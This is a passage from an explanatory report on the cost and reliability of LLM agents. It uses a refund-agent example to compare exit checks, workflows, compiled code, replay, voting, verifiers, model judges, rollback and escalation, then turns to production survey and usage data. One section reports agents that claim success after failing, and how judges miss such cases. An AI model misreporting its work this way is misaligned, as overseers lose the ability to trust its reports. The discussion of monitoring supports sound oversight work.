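In the refund example, the agent loses access to the payment tool and can only propose a refund. The conditions C might require that the amount not exceed the item's price, the money go to the original card, the purchase fall within the return period, and the claim have no earlier refund. Four runs on the cracked bottle could then end like this:

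| What the agent does | Proposed refund | Exit check |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the order by its number | $25 to the original card | Accepted |
| Finds the order by email address and words the apology differently | $25 to the original card | Accepted, and equivalent to the run above |
| Refunds the whole order | $60 to the original card | Rejected |
| Deducts $10 for wear | $15 to the original card | Accepted, but not equivalent |

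The $15 refund passes because the conditions set a maximum but no minimum. An exit check guarantees that a result is permissible, but the agent may give a different permissible result next time. If the shop wants every such customer to receive the same amount, it can calculate the amount in code. Mandl and colleagues recommend moving decisions into fixed rules like this when consistency matters.

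The check also misses anything people forgot to include in the requirements. In one example, an agent adds validation of bank account numbers to a payment system, but the requirements don't say whether lowercase letters are allowed. A version that accepts them and a version that rejects them both pass the check.

How strict the check should be depends on how easy the result is to check and to undo:

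| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Give the agent a lot of freedom and accept results automatically | Accept results, then review a sample |
| Irreversible | Give the agent little freedom and check strictly before it acts | Require human approval, or don't use a model |

A long job can pass through several exit checks. If one part fails, the agent restarts from the last accepted state. This can also save money, because the next part doesn't need the full history. Two 10-step runs of the refund agent, with a short record passed between them, cost $0.29 with caching, compared with $0.39 for one 20-step run. Mandl and colleagues haven't yet tested their model in practice.

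### Fixed workflows

A fixed workflow suits a task where every case needs the same steps. It suits HotpotQA badly, because a second search often depends on what the first one found. Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared several designs on those questions:

| Design | F1 score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without searching | 0.07 | 93 |
| Workflow with one search | 0.16 | 451 |
| Workflow with two searches | 0.17 | 514 |
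| Workflow with a search and a check | 0.06 | 1,041 |
| Free loop | 0.27 | 547 |

The one-search workflow used 18% fewer tokens than the free loop, but its answers were much worse. The added check made them even worse and doubled the cost.

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested two open models on tasks whose four steps always come in the same order. One task was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, and the other was to classify ten contract clauses. The models did each task 100 times without limits, then 100 times in a harness that fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step, validated each tool's output and restricted retries. In a third version, the model also had to write a plan that matched a schema before it could use any tool.

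The table shows how many runs had a record that exactly matched the most common one:

| Task | Model | No limits | Several limits | Limits and plan check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Loans | Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contracts | Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Contracts | Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Without the plan check, the limits helped in one case, made things worse in two and had no significant effect in the other. (The abstract incorrectly says that all four cases reached 100% with the plan check.)

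However, most of the runs that Dhage counted as different were the same by the equivalence test, because they differed only in how the models worded their plans. For example, a plan that said "Load Document" instead of "load_document" counted as a different run. With the plan check, the harness recorded every valid plan in a standard form, which removed those differences from the record. Even before the plan check, 97–100% of runs were correct, and the tools, their order and the final output were nearly identical in successful runs.

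The savings are more useful evidence. With all the limits in place, the agents used 15–17% fewer tokens than without any. Qwen also finished 14–25% sooner, but Gemma took 41–47% longer, possibly because it had to rewrite its plans more often. On these simple tasks, the limits also improved control without reducing accuracy. But if a refund needed a step outside the workflow, such as asking for a photo of the damage, the agent couldn't add it.

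### Programs that a model writes once

A model can also write a program that ordinary software then runs each time the task comes up. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues call this compiling in *Compiled AI* (2026). Before anyone uses the program, it has to pass checks for security, valid code, successful execution and correct output on examples with known answers.

In a test on 400 function-calling tasks from BFCL, the compiled programs completed 96%. The final check found all 16 failures before deployment, which was possible because the researchers had the correct answers.

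Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, and running it took none. Asking the model each time took 552 tokens per request, so the method breaks even after

9,600 / 552 ≈ 17 requests

At 1,000 requests, the compiled approach uses 57 times fewer tokens. The compiled programs also gave the same output every time, while the model did so 95% of the time, and they took 4.5 milliseconds instead of two seconds.

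The token count doesn't include the work of specifying the task and collecting test cases. If that takes an engineer a day at $60 an hour, the shop spends $480, about what it costs to have the agent process 1,200 refunds. That expense is small for a shop that handles thousands of refunds a month, but hard to justify for a task that comes up twice a year.

Code alone does badly with messy input. On 5,680 scanned invoices from many vendors, a program without a model extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, while a model that read each invoice extracted 80.0%. A combined system, in which code controlled the steps and a model read the fields, also extracted 80.0% of the key fields correctly and did better than the model alone on the individual lines of the invoices (80.4% against 74.5%). It typically took 2.7 seconds per invoice, compared with 6.3 for the model alone, but about a tenth of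 invoices needed retries, which raised its average to 10.3 seconds.

A refund program could work the same way. The model would read the customer's message and extract the item and the reason for the complaint, in a format that constrained decoding enforces. Code would then check the dates, calculate the amount and request the payment. The model could still misread the message, but it couldn't apply a made-up returns policy.

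If the policy changes, someone has to update the program and test it again, whereas an agent running in a free loop would only need the new policy text in its instructions. Trooskens and colleagues recommend reserving agents for open-ended tasks, where the steps aren't known until the work begins.

### Replaying a recorded run

Replaying an agent's earlier run doesn't even require writing a program. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP engine, which records an agent's first run of a scheduled task, such as logging the weather every half hour. The engine replaces the parts that change, such as the date, with placeholders, then repeats the tool calls on later runs without a model.

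The paper's title claims 99% success and 99% lower token use, but no experiment measures the success rate. The success claim is based on an argument that once a recording is correct, every replay will also be correct unless the infrastructure fails.

The token savings are calculated, not measured. A task that runs every half hour runs 1,440 times a month and would use 720,000 tokens at 500 per run. Recording it once takes 1,050 tokens, a saving of 99.85%. For a daily task, the saving is 93%. In tests, 100 replays of one recording all made the same tool calls in the same order, and replay cut the average time for a three-step weather task from 7.8 seconds to 0.9 seconds.

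Replaying a recorded run doesn't raise the average success rate unless someone checks the recording. The refund agent gets 82% of its 20-step runs right. If the shop recorded one unchecked run and replayed it for identical cases, there would be an 82% chance that every replay was right and an 18% chance that every replay was wrong, so the expected share of correct refunds would still be 82%. If a clerk spends two minutes checking the recording, which costs $1, the shop can avoid almost all of those errors, because one check covers every replay.

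That gain lasts only while the situation stays the same. LOOP recordings can't contain branches, and the engine doesn't check whether a tool's output still makes sense. If a step fails, the engine logs the error and tries again at the next scheduled time, so a permanent change to a tool would make the step fail every time. Wang and colleagues suggest making new recordings periodically.

AgentRR, the replay system from Feng and colleagues, handles change better in principle, because it can fall back from an exact recording to a more general plan. But a model then has to turn that plan into actions, which brings back some of the cost and uncertainty.

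The paper's example is an online form. An OpenAI agent spent about three minutes on it without finishing, while AgentRR filled it in quickly. The paper gives no success rates, and one example can't show how often the system works. The example does show that replay can be too strict, because AgentRR would not fill in the "date" field after the "gate" field. The form allowed that order, but no recorded run had used it.

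### Keeping an agent for the exceptions

A shop can use a program for some refunds and an agent for others. Suppose the program makes one small model call to read each message, at a cost of 1 cent, then handles 80% of refunds itself and passes the rest to the agent. If the agent still takes 20 steps per refund, the average cost falls from $0.39 to about $0.09. Even if the remaining refunds are harder and take 30 steps each, the average is $0.16.

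The 80% also become more predictable, because the code applies the same rules every time. For these refunds, the shop lowers its costs and gains control and certainty, so the three goals don't conflict. But the shop gives up the agent's ability to notice something the rules don't cover. If a customer writes that the bottle cracked and cut her hand, a program that looks only for the item and the reason would refund $25 and close the case. An agent or a clerk might recognise that she needs a different kind of help.

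## Paying for certainty with extra model calls

When a refund does need an agent, the shop can use extra model calls to make the result more reliable. The harness can request each step several times and take a vote, check each step before carrying it out, check every few steps and go back if something is wrong, or pass uncertain decisions to a stronger model or a person.

One call-unit is the average cost of an ordinary call by the refund agent, about 2 cents with caching. A 20-step refund with no checks costs 20 call-units and, with a 1% chance of error at each step, succeeds 82% of the time.

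### Repeat and vote

The simplest way to gain certainty from extra model calls is for the harness to send the same request several times and carry out the most common reply. Each reply must only propose an action, so that the harness issues at most one refund, for example, however many times it calls the model.

A fixed number of votes wastes calls on easy steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep requesting replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

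p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When p is 99% and the winner needs a lead of two votes, voting picks the wrong step about once in 10,000 steps. The refund agent would then succeed in 99.8% of its 20-step runs. Each run would cost about 41 units, because the first two replies nearly always agree.

Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead. Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. They used 20 disks, which took over a million moves, and their system made no errors. If each step has a 1% error rate, the formula gives a lead of three votes a 34% chance of getting through the whole puzzle. A lead of four raises the chance to 99% and takes about four calls per move.

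The system used relatively small models without extended reasoning. Each call made a single move and saw only what that move required. The harness also threw away replies with warning signs such as bad formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. (As the researchers acknowledge, a short program can solve this puzzle. They used it to test whether models can carry out a very long series of dependent steps.)

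Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. If the refund agent misreads a clause in 60% of its replies, sampling until one reading leads by three votes gives the right reading 23% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reply.

#### How many votes a close decision needs

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao and colleagues give the full formula for their lower limit on the average number of calls N, when the agent gets no feedback and a mistake leaves no later trace:

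N ≥ n/(4γ²) × ln(n/(8δ))

Here n is the number of steps and δ is the acceptable chance that the whole run fails. The gap γ is the probability of the right step minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. The proof covers gaps of up to 0.5.

The gap between how often the model is right and how often it is wrong matters far more than the other two quantities. For a 20-step run with a 1% chance of failure, a model that is right 75% of the time and wrong 25% needs at least 110 calls, while one that is right 55% of the time and wrong 45% needs at least 2,760. If the shop had a perfect check that cost half as much as a call, the harness could retry each step until it passed, and the run would cost about as much as 55 calls even with the weaker model.

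### Errors that voters share

The figure of 41 units for 99.8% success depends on errors being independent. If the 1% error rate instead comes from one decision in 100 that the agent gets wrong every time, voting doubles the cost and leaves the success rate at 82%. Repeated errors of this kind help explain why majority votes did so little for Mehta's agents.

Different models also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of multiple-choice questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

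*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N voters who are right:

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. Otherwise it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. N voters reduce the variance only as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters would.

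*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models judging the same items, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges.

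More capable voters don't remove this limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that remains with unlimited voters, using a statistical model where a hidden common factor influences all of them. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation between voters' hidden scores is 0.5, the majority is still wrong about 12% of the time.

Choosing voters that differ helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable but less diverse groups. The diverse groups produced fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, though usually by less than two per 100 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because more votes ended without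 a majority. A shop could still call a clerk when the vote is split.

### Repeating whole runs

Voting costs more when each vote requires a complete run with its own searches and growing history. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared five strategies using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Two benchmarks, HotpotQA and FEVER, required the agent to search for evidence. In FEVER, the agent decides whether sources support a claim. GSM8K contains school math problems that need almost no tools.

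| Strategy | HotpotQA: accuracy, tokens | FEVER: accuracy, tokens | GSM8K: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 38.3%, 9,162 | 62.2%, 3,508 | 75.7%, 3,720 |
| One run, then revise the answer | 39.2%, 12,399 | 63.7%, 5,996 | 85.9%, 4,752 |
| Three runs and a vote | 44.4%, 27,846 | 63.3%, 10,752 | 79.2%, 11,434 |
| Three runs and a call to combine them | 42.8%, 35,398 | 66.7%, 15,037 | 87.7%, 13,945 |
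| Up to seven tries, with a critique after each | 46.0%, 46,567 | 78.4%, 18,715 | 84.7%, 5,676 |

For each additional correct answer, revising the answer used about 10,000 extra tokens on GSM8K, while voting used about 306,000 on HotpotQA. On FEVER, the 1.1-point gain from voting was much smaller than the variation between repetitions of the experiment.

The last row is too optimistic because the program stopped retrying as soon as the answer matched the answer key. A shop has no answer key for a live refund, so the agent could use more tokens and might also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

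Simhadri also calculated how much each strategy could achieve under a fixed token budget. The calculation used the logs of finished runs, starting with the tasks that used the fewest tokens. No agent had to work within a budget, so the curves can't show how agents would behave if they knew they had one.

These results suggest that a tight budget should go first to a single run and perhaps a revision. Repeated runs are easier to justify when the task mostly requires reasoning.

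### Check each step

When a verifier inside the loop rejects a proposed step, the agent can propose it again. Zhao and colleagues calculate what this achieves when the verifier itself makes mistakes. Their formula uses these quantities:

- ε is the chance that a proposed step is wrong.
- p_a is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong step.
- p_r is the chance that it rejects a right step.
- t is the number of checks that each proposal has to pass.
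- c is the cost of one check in call-units.

The probabilities that a proposal is right and accepted (a), or wrong and accepted (b), are

a = (1 − ε)(1 − p_r)^t

b = ε × p_a^t

An accepted step is therefore wrong with probability q = b/(a + b). For a run of n steps,

chance of success = (1 − q)^n

average cost = n(1 + tc)/(a + b)

Dividing by a + b accounts for the steps that the agent has to propose again.

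Suppose the shop's verifier accepts 20% of wrong steps, rejects 5% of right ones and costs half a model call. With one check per step, q falls from 1% to 0.21%. The table shows the results for a 20-step refund, with the last column giving the extra spending for each additional refund that succeeds:

| Checks per step | Chance of success | Cost in call-units | Extra cost per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
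| 0 | 82% | 20 | |
| 1 | 96% | 32 | $1.64 |
| 2 | 99% | 45 | $7.70 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 59 | $39 |

If a typical mistake loses the shop $25, it should pay for two checks but not a third.

Adding checks improves accuracy only if the verifier accepts wrong steps less often than right ones. The checks also have to be independent, because repeating a check can't catch errors that the verifier always misses. Suppose the verifier always accepts 20% of wrong steps and always rejects the other 80%. One check still gives 96% success for 32 units. A second check raises the total to 45 units, but success stays at 96% because the same wrong steps pass again.

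Retrying has a similar weakness. If the agent proposes the same wrong refund every time, each attempt has a 20% chance of getting past the verifier. A harness that keeps retrying will accept the mistake after five attempts on average. It would be safer for the harness to stop after two or three rejections and ask a clerk.

The acceptance rates are also hard to measure. In experiments with GPT-6 Astra, Zhao and colleagues found that the verifier treated natural mistakes differently from mistakes the researchers had planted. A team that tests its verifier on planted mistakes could therefore get the wrong value for p_a.

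### How well models judge agents

Many operators use another language model as the verifier because it can read almost anything, but its accuracy depends heavily on what it is given. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single errors in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of error left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the error type.

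The judge couldn't have detected any of these errors, because it saw exactly the same text as in the correct runs and would have flagged those just as often. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full run and told it to check each step, it flagged every error of these four types and none of 100 correct runs. The support desk was simple and the errors were artificial, so a judge will probably do worse on real runs.

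Results on other benchmarks are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), model judges misclassified 9–24% of runs by agents operating phones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which the agent reported success but had failed. In some customer-service tasks, such runs made up nearly half of all failures. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many as the best model judge, and they were about 3,300 times faster. But the classifiers learned from labelled runs of the same kind, so a shop would first have to label some of its own.

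An operator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them, as *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, recommends. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad refunds, wrongly flags 5% of good ones and flags 10% of all refunds. The true failure rate f then satisfies

0.80f + 0.05(1 − f) = 0.10

so f is 6.7%. The correction may stop working when the shop changes its agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so rates measured on one agent don't necessarily apply to another. It recommends checking a random sample of the judge's decisions.

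### Check at intervals and roll back

The harness can check the agent's work every k steps instead of after each one. It saves the state before each run of k steps, and if the check fails, it restores that state and the agent repeats all k steps. A smaller k requires more checks but leaves fewer steps to repeat after an error.

Zhao and colleagues give the average cost with a perfect verifier:

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

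There are n/k segments, and each attempt at a segment costs k calls plus the check. The last factor is the average number of attempts, because an attempt succeeds only if all k steps are right. The cheapest interval is

k* = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε)

When errors are rare and checks are cheap, this is close to √(c/ε).

With a 1% step error rate and a perfect check that costs half a call, the cheapest interval between checks, k*, is 6.8 steps. Checking the 20-step refund every five steps costs 23.1 units, compared with 30.3 for checking every step. A $1 check by a clerk costs as much as 51 model calls and raises k* to about 50, so the clerk should check the refund only once, at the end.

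Checking less often saves money only if each check has a fixed cost. If the verifier has to read every step in the segment and its cost grows in proportion, longer intervals don't reduce the cost of checking, and it is best to check after every step.

Imperfect and perfect checks can work together. In one example from the paper, a chain of 1,020 steps costs 1.81 units per step with rollback alone and 1.63 with two imperfect checks on every step. Combining one imperfect check per step with a perfect check every 51 steps lowers the cost to 1.41, because the imperfect checks remove most errors early and the harness seldom has to repeat a long segment.

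#### The experiments with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested rollback on chains of 16 calculations. At each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. It made an error in about 4.9% of steps. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains ended with the right number. When the harness checked every four steps, 99 did, and chains used an average of 25.2 call-units instead of 16.

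The researchers had used separate data to choose the interval and predict the cost beforehand, and their prediction was also 25.2. In another test, they counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 calls. Of the intervals they tried, the ones with the lowest cost were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted.

An ordinary program combined the constants for each segment into a single formula and used it to check the model's result. That program could have done the whole calculation without a model. The experiment is good evidence for the cost formula, but it doesn't show that an agent could reach 99% on a task where only another model can judge the work.

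Error rates also varied too much between states to fit a simple model of independent errors with one common rate. However, Zhao and colleagues prove that if the error rate always stays within a known range, the average cost still lies between the values of T(k) at the two ends of that range. If the refund agent's step error rate varied between 0.2% and 1.8%, a perfect check every five steps would cost between 22.2 and 24.1 units. The error rate must stay within the range after every rollback, so the result doesn't cover a step that the agent always gets wrong.

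A much smaller test used voting on these chains, with 15 votes per step. All six chains succeeded, and all 96 decisions made by vote were correct.

#### What the harness can't restore

Rollback restores the agent's context and any files or database entries that the harness has saved, but it cannot undo a sent email or a bank transfer. The shop should therefore place a check just before the payment, even if the formula suggests a later one. Steps that only look something up can be checked less often.

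Rollback is easier in a research simulator than in a shop, because a simulator can be reset completely. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, rewound agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and let them continue without new advice. With a monitor that had learned where rerunning helps, the success rate rose by 4.6 percentage points for one model and 9.4 for another. A shop could likewise rewind an agent handling a refund, as long as the agent had not yet sent a message or payment.

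### Pass uncertain decisions to a stronger model

A harness can let a cheap model make most decisions and call an expensive one when the cheap model seems unsure. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, measure uncertainty by how improbable the model's own words were:

U = −(1/L) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here L is the number of tokens in the proposed action, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i. If U is above a threshold, the harness discards the proposal and the stronger model decides. The researchers used 100 practice tasks to set the threshold so that the stronger model would make about five decisions per task.

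These are the results on 400 ALFWorld tasks:

| Who decides | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 on random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 on uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Calling GPT-5.2 for about 15% of the steps worked as well as calling it for every step, at little more than a third of the price. But most of the improvement didn't depend on measuring uncertainty. Calling GPT-5.2 at random raised the success rate by 8.7 points, and choosing the uncertain steps added another 3.8. On a second benchmark, in which the agent navigates a grid, the two models together reached 95.0% and GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%. Both models are now out of date.

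Escalating on uncertain steps cost more than escalating on random ones because the small model tended to become uncertain late in a failing run, when the history was long. Switching models can also lose the prompt cache. If the refund agent switches at its fifteenth call, the new model has to process 30,000 tokens at full price, which costs 15 cents at $5 per million. Staying with the original model would have cost about 2.4 cents with caching. The stronger model's higher price would add to the cost of switching.

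#### Detecting failure and knowing where to help

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether an agent's uncertainty indicates where it needs help. They took 1,864 runs by two open models on three benchmarks and tried four kinds of help at every step: a reflection by the agent, a critique, an action from a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. After each one, they let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 continuations.

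Uncertainty was moderately good at identifying runs that would fail. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a classifier that combined 14 signals gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one up to 73% of the time. Finding the step at which to help was much harder. When the help was advice based on past failures, the best single signal had a typical rank correlation of only 0.15 with how much the advice improved the result. The signals that best detected failure also differed from those that best located a useful step.

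When the researchers intervened at a random step, every kind of help they tried lowered the scores of runs that would have succeeded without it. On AppWorld, helping in every run reduced one model's success rate by 9.9 percentage points.

Li and colleagues trained a monitor on the measured effects of helping an agent and limited how often it could disturb successful runs. The monitor improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing, by 7.8 points on average. To train it, they had to rerun agents from every step with every kind of help. That may be affordable for a company that processes the same kind of request thousands of times, but would be hard to justify for a new or rare task.

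#### What it costs to measure uncertainty

Some measures of uncertainty are free, while others can double an agent's token use. An average AppWorld step by Gemma-4-31B, one of the two models that Li and colleagues tested, used 7,529 tokens. The signals added the following:

| Signal | Extra tokens if the model reads the context again | Extra tokens if the context is cached |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the tokens in the action | 0 | 0 |
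| Probability of "true" when the harness asks whether the action is right | 7,559 | 33 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 7,604 | 75 |

The last column leaves out the cached context. A company that rents the model would still pay the cached price for reading it.

The free signal requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers. The agent's stated confidence can be used with any model but may contain little information. For example, Gemma's stated confidence was at its maximum in 86% of its steps.

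On AppWorld with Gemma, the help itself took between 2,261 tokens for a reflection and 6,515 for an action from a stronger model. That was only 4–11% of the tokens that intervening added. The rest went to the extra steps the agent took afterwards.

### Deciding when more certainty is worth buying

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, give a simple rule for an agent that can pay to look something up before it answers. It should do so if

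γ × (chance of being right afterwards) ≥ chance of being right now

In this rule, γ is the share of the reward left after paying for the search. A check that raises the refund agent's chance of success from 82% to 96% is worth making if it costs less than about 15% of the value of a correct refund.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, and a model's stated confidence usually isn't accurate enough. On a set of factual questions, Ding and colleagues found an average gap of 62 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A correction learned from questions with known answers reduced the gap to 3 points. The shop could learn a similar correction from past refunds that a clerk has reviewed.

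Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical guarantee in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*. They train a small program to choose between a cheap model's answer, an expensive model's answer and another round of work. On two question-answering benchmarks, their method cost up to 30% less than other cost-saving methods.

The guarantee is limited because the system can return a set of several answers. The guarantee might be, for example, that in 90% of cases the set includes the right answer if any sequence of choices would have produced it, so it still holds when both models are wrong in every round. The shop can't pay two different refunds, so a clerk would have to handle any set with more than one answer.

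Sending uncertain refunds to a clerk can be worthwhile even when the uncertainty signal is mediocre. Suppose the shop's signal rates a failed refund as more uncertain than a successful one 73% of the time, as the best classifier did on AppWorld, and the scores of failed and successful refunds follow bell curves of equal width. If a clerk handles the most uncertain 20% of refunds at $1 each and makes no mistakes, the failure rate falls from 18% to about 10%. That costs an average of 20 cents per refund, or about $2.60 per failure avoided. Checking each step once costs less, at $1.64 per failure avoided, if the verifier is as good as the example assumes. But a clerk may catch a mistake that the agent and a model judge would both make.

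## What deployed systems show about cost and oversight

Most of the figures so far come from experiments. A company that runs an agent every day also pays for staff to check its work, for waste and for accidents, and the evidence on these costs is weaker. The best evidence comes from usage logs, which record what agents and users did, but most of these logs are held by the companies that sell the agents. Surveys and interviews record what people say they do. Companies choose which figures to announce, and an anecdote shows only that something can happen. None of the figures below comes from audited accounts.

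### How companies build their agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Their main survey results cover 86 systems that were in production or being piloted.

Developers reported that 68% of these agents take at most ten steps before someone intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had fixed the order of the main tasks in advance. For instance, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. The model can choose how to proceed only within each task. One team let its agent explore freely, but only in a sandbox with strict automated tests.

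People also do much of the checking. In the survey, 74% of developers relied on people to judge the agent's output, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people review its decisions. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, so they compared versions of the agent on live users or asked experts for feedback.

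When developers ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance, which includes reliability, first, while 17% put compliance first and 3% governance. Interviewed teams described gaps in their tests, more errors on complex tasks, and trouble connecting agents to older systems. Some kept an old model running because a newer one would have broken their agent.

Cost was a smaller worry. Teams said even the best models cost very little to run compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time they saved. One exception was a team with so many requests that it trained an open model to run on its own GPUs. But the interviews ended in November 2025, before the budget overruns of 2026.

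The percentages are rough. Only 60 developers answered the question about steps and 31 answered the one about evaluation, so even random samples of those sizes would have margins of error of about 12 and 15 percentage points. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues found participants through their own networks, events and social media. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

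### Do companies give up autonomy to gain reliability?

In interviews, development teams told Pan and colleagues that they deliberately limit their agents' autonomy to keep them reliable. For example, an agent that investigates outages can write a report for an engineer but can't change the live system. Other agents work in a sandbox until their changes pass a check, or have the same access rights as the person using them.

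The benefits to the companies are harder to establish, because the study doesn't compare the same agent with and without its limits. It also covers only systems that reached users or a pilot phase, so it omits agents that failed earlier, whether they had tight limits or none. Short runs also have other explanations, since some teams limited steps to get faster answers and some tasks need only a few steps.

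Developers more clearly sacrifice speed. Sixty-six percent could accept a response time of minutes or more, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. That leaves time for the extra checks and votes described in the previous section, if the company will pay for them.

### What usage logs show

Logs from a coding agent suggest that users loosen their control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

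Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but experienced users might also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction. Users interrupted most often to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this changed little. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

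Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible calls were spread randomly across runs, about 15% of runs with 20 tool calls would contain at least one. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

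These logs come from a company that sells the agent, and a Claude model classified them. Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, and it couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. A person being "involved" doesn't mean that they approved the particular call.

The survey may show tighter control of agents than the logs do because the two cover different work. Nearly half of the tool calls in the logs were for software engineering, where tests catch many mistakes and earlier versions of the code are easy to restore. An insurer, by contrast, may learn that its agent was wrong only when a patient's treatment is delayed.

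Results from Anthropic's own staff count against a strict trade-off between autonomy and success. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A better model or more practised users can apparently increase both autonomy and success, though Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed to the gain.

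### Falling prices and rising bills

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated this from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost had dropped by about 47% per quarter since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in the summary *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that they looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates.

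The price in their main example fell much faster than the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, whereas the average rate of 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold over 18 months. Other estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. None of Epoch's five benchmarks covers customer service or software projects, so the rate for an agent's work could be quite different.

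Meanwhile, total spending has risen. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the cost of a token halved in the year to December 2025 while companies' token use grew by 450%. These figures imply that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level (0.5 × 5.5).

Rogelberg also cites an index from the data firm Silicon Data that shows the price of a token falling by more than 90% since 2023. A tenfold drop over about three years is a little more than twofold a year, far slower than the 13-fold drop in the price of the same work. The gap exists largely because a small, cheap model can now do what once took a large one. A company gets the 13-fold saving only if it keeps giving agents the same work and switches to the cheapest model that can do it. If it always moves to the strongest model, it pays for better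 work instead.

### Why bills rise

A company's bill for model use is a product of four factors:

spending = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × price per token

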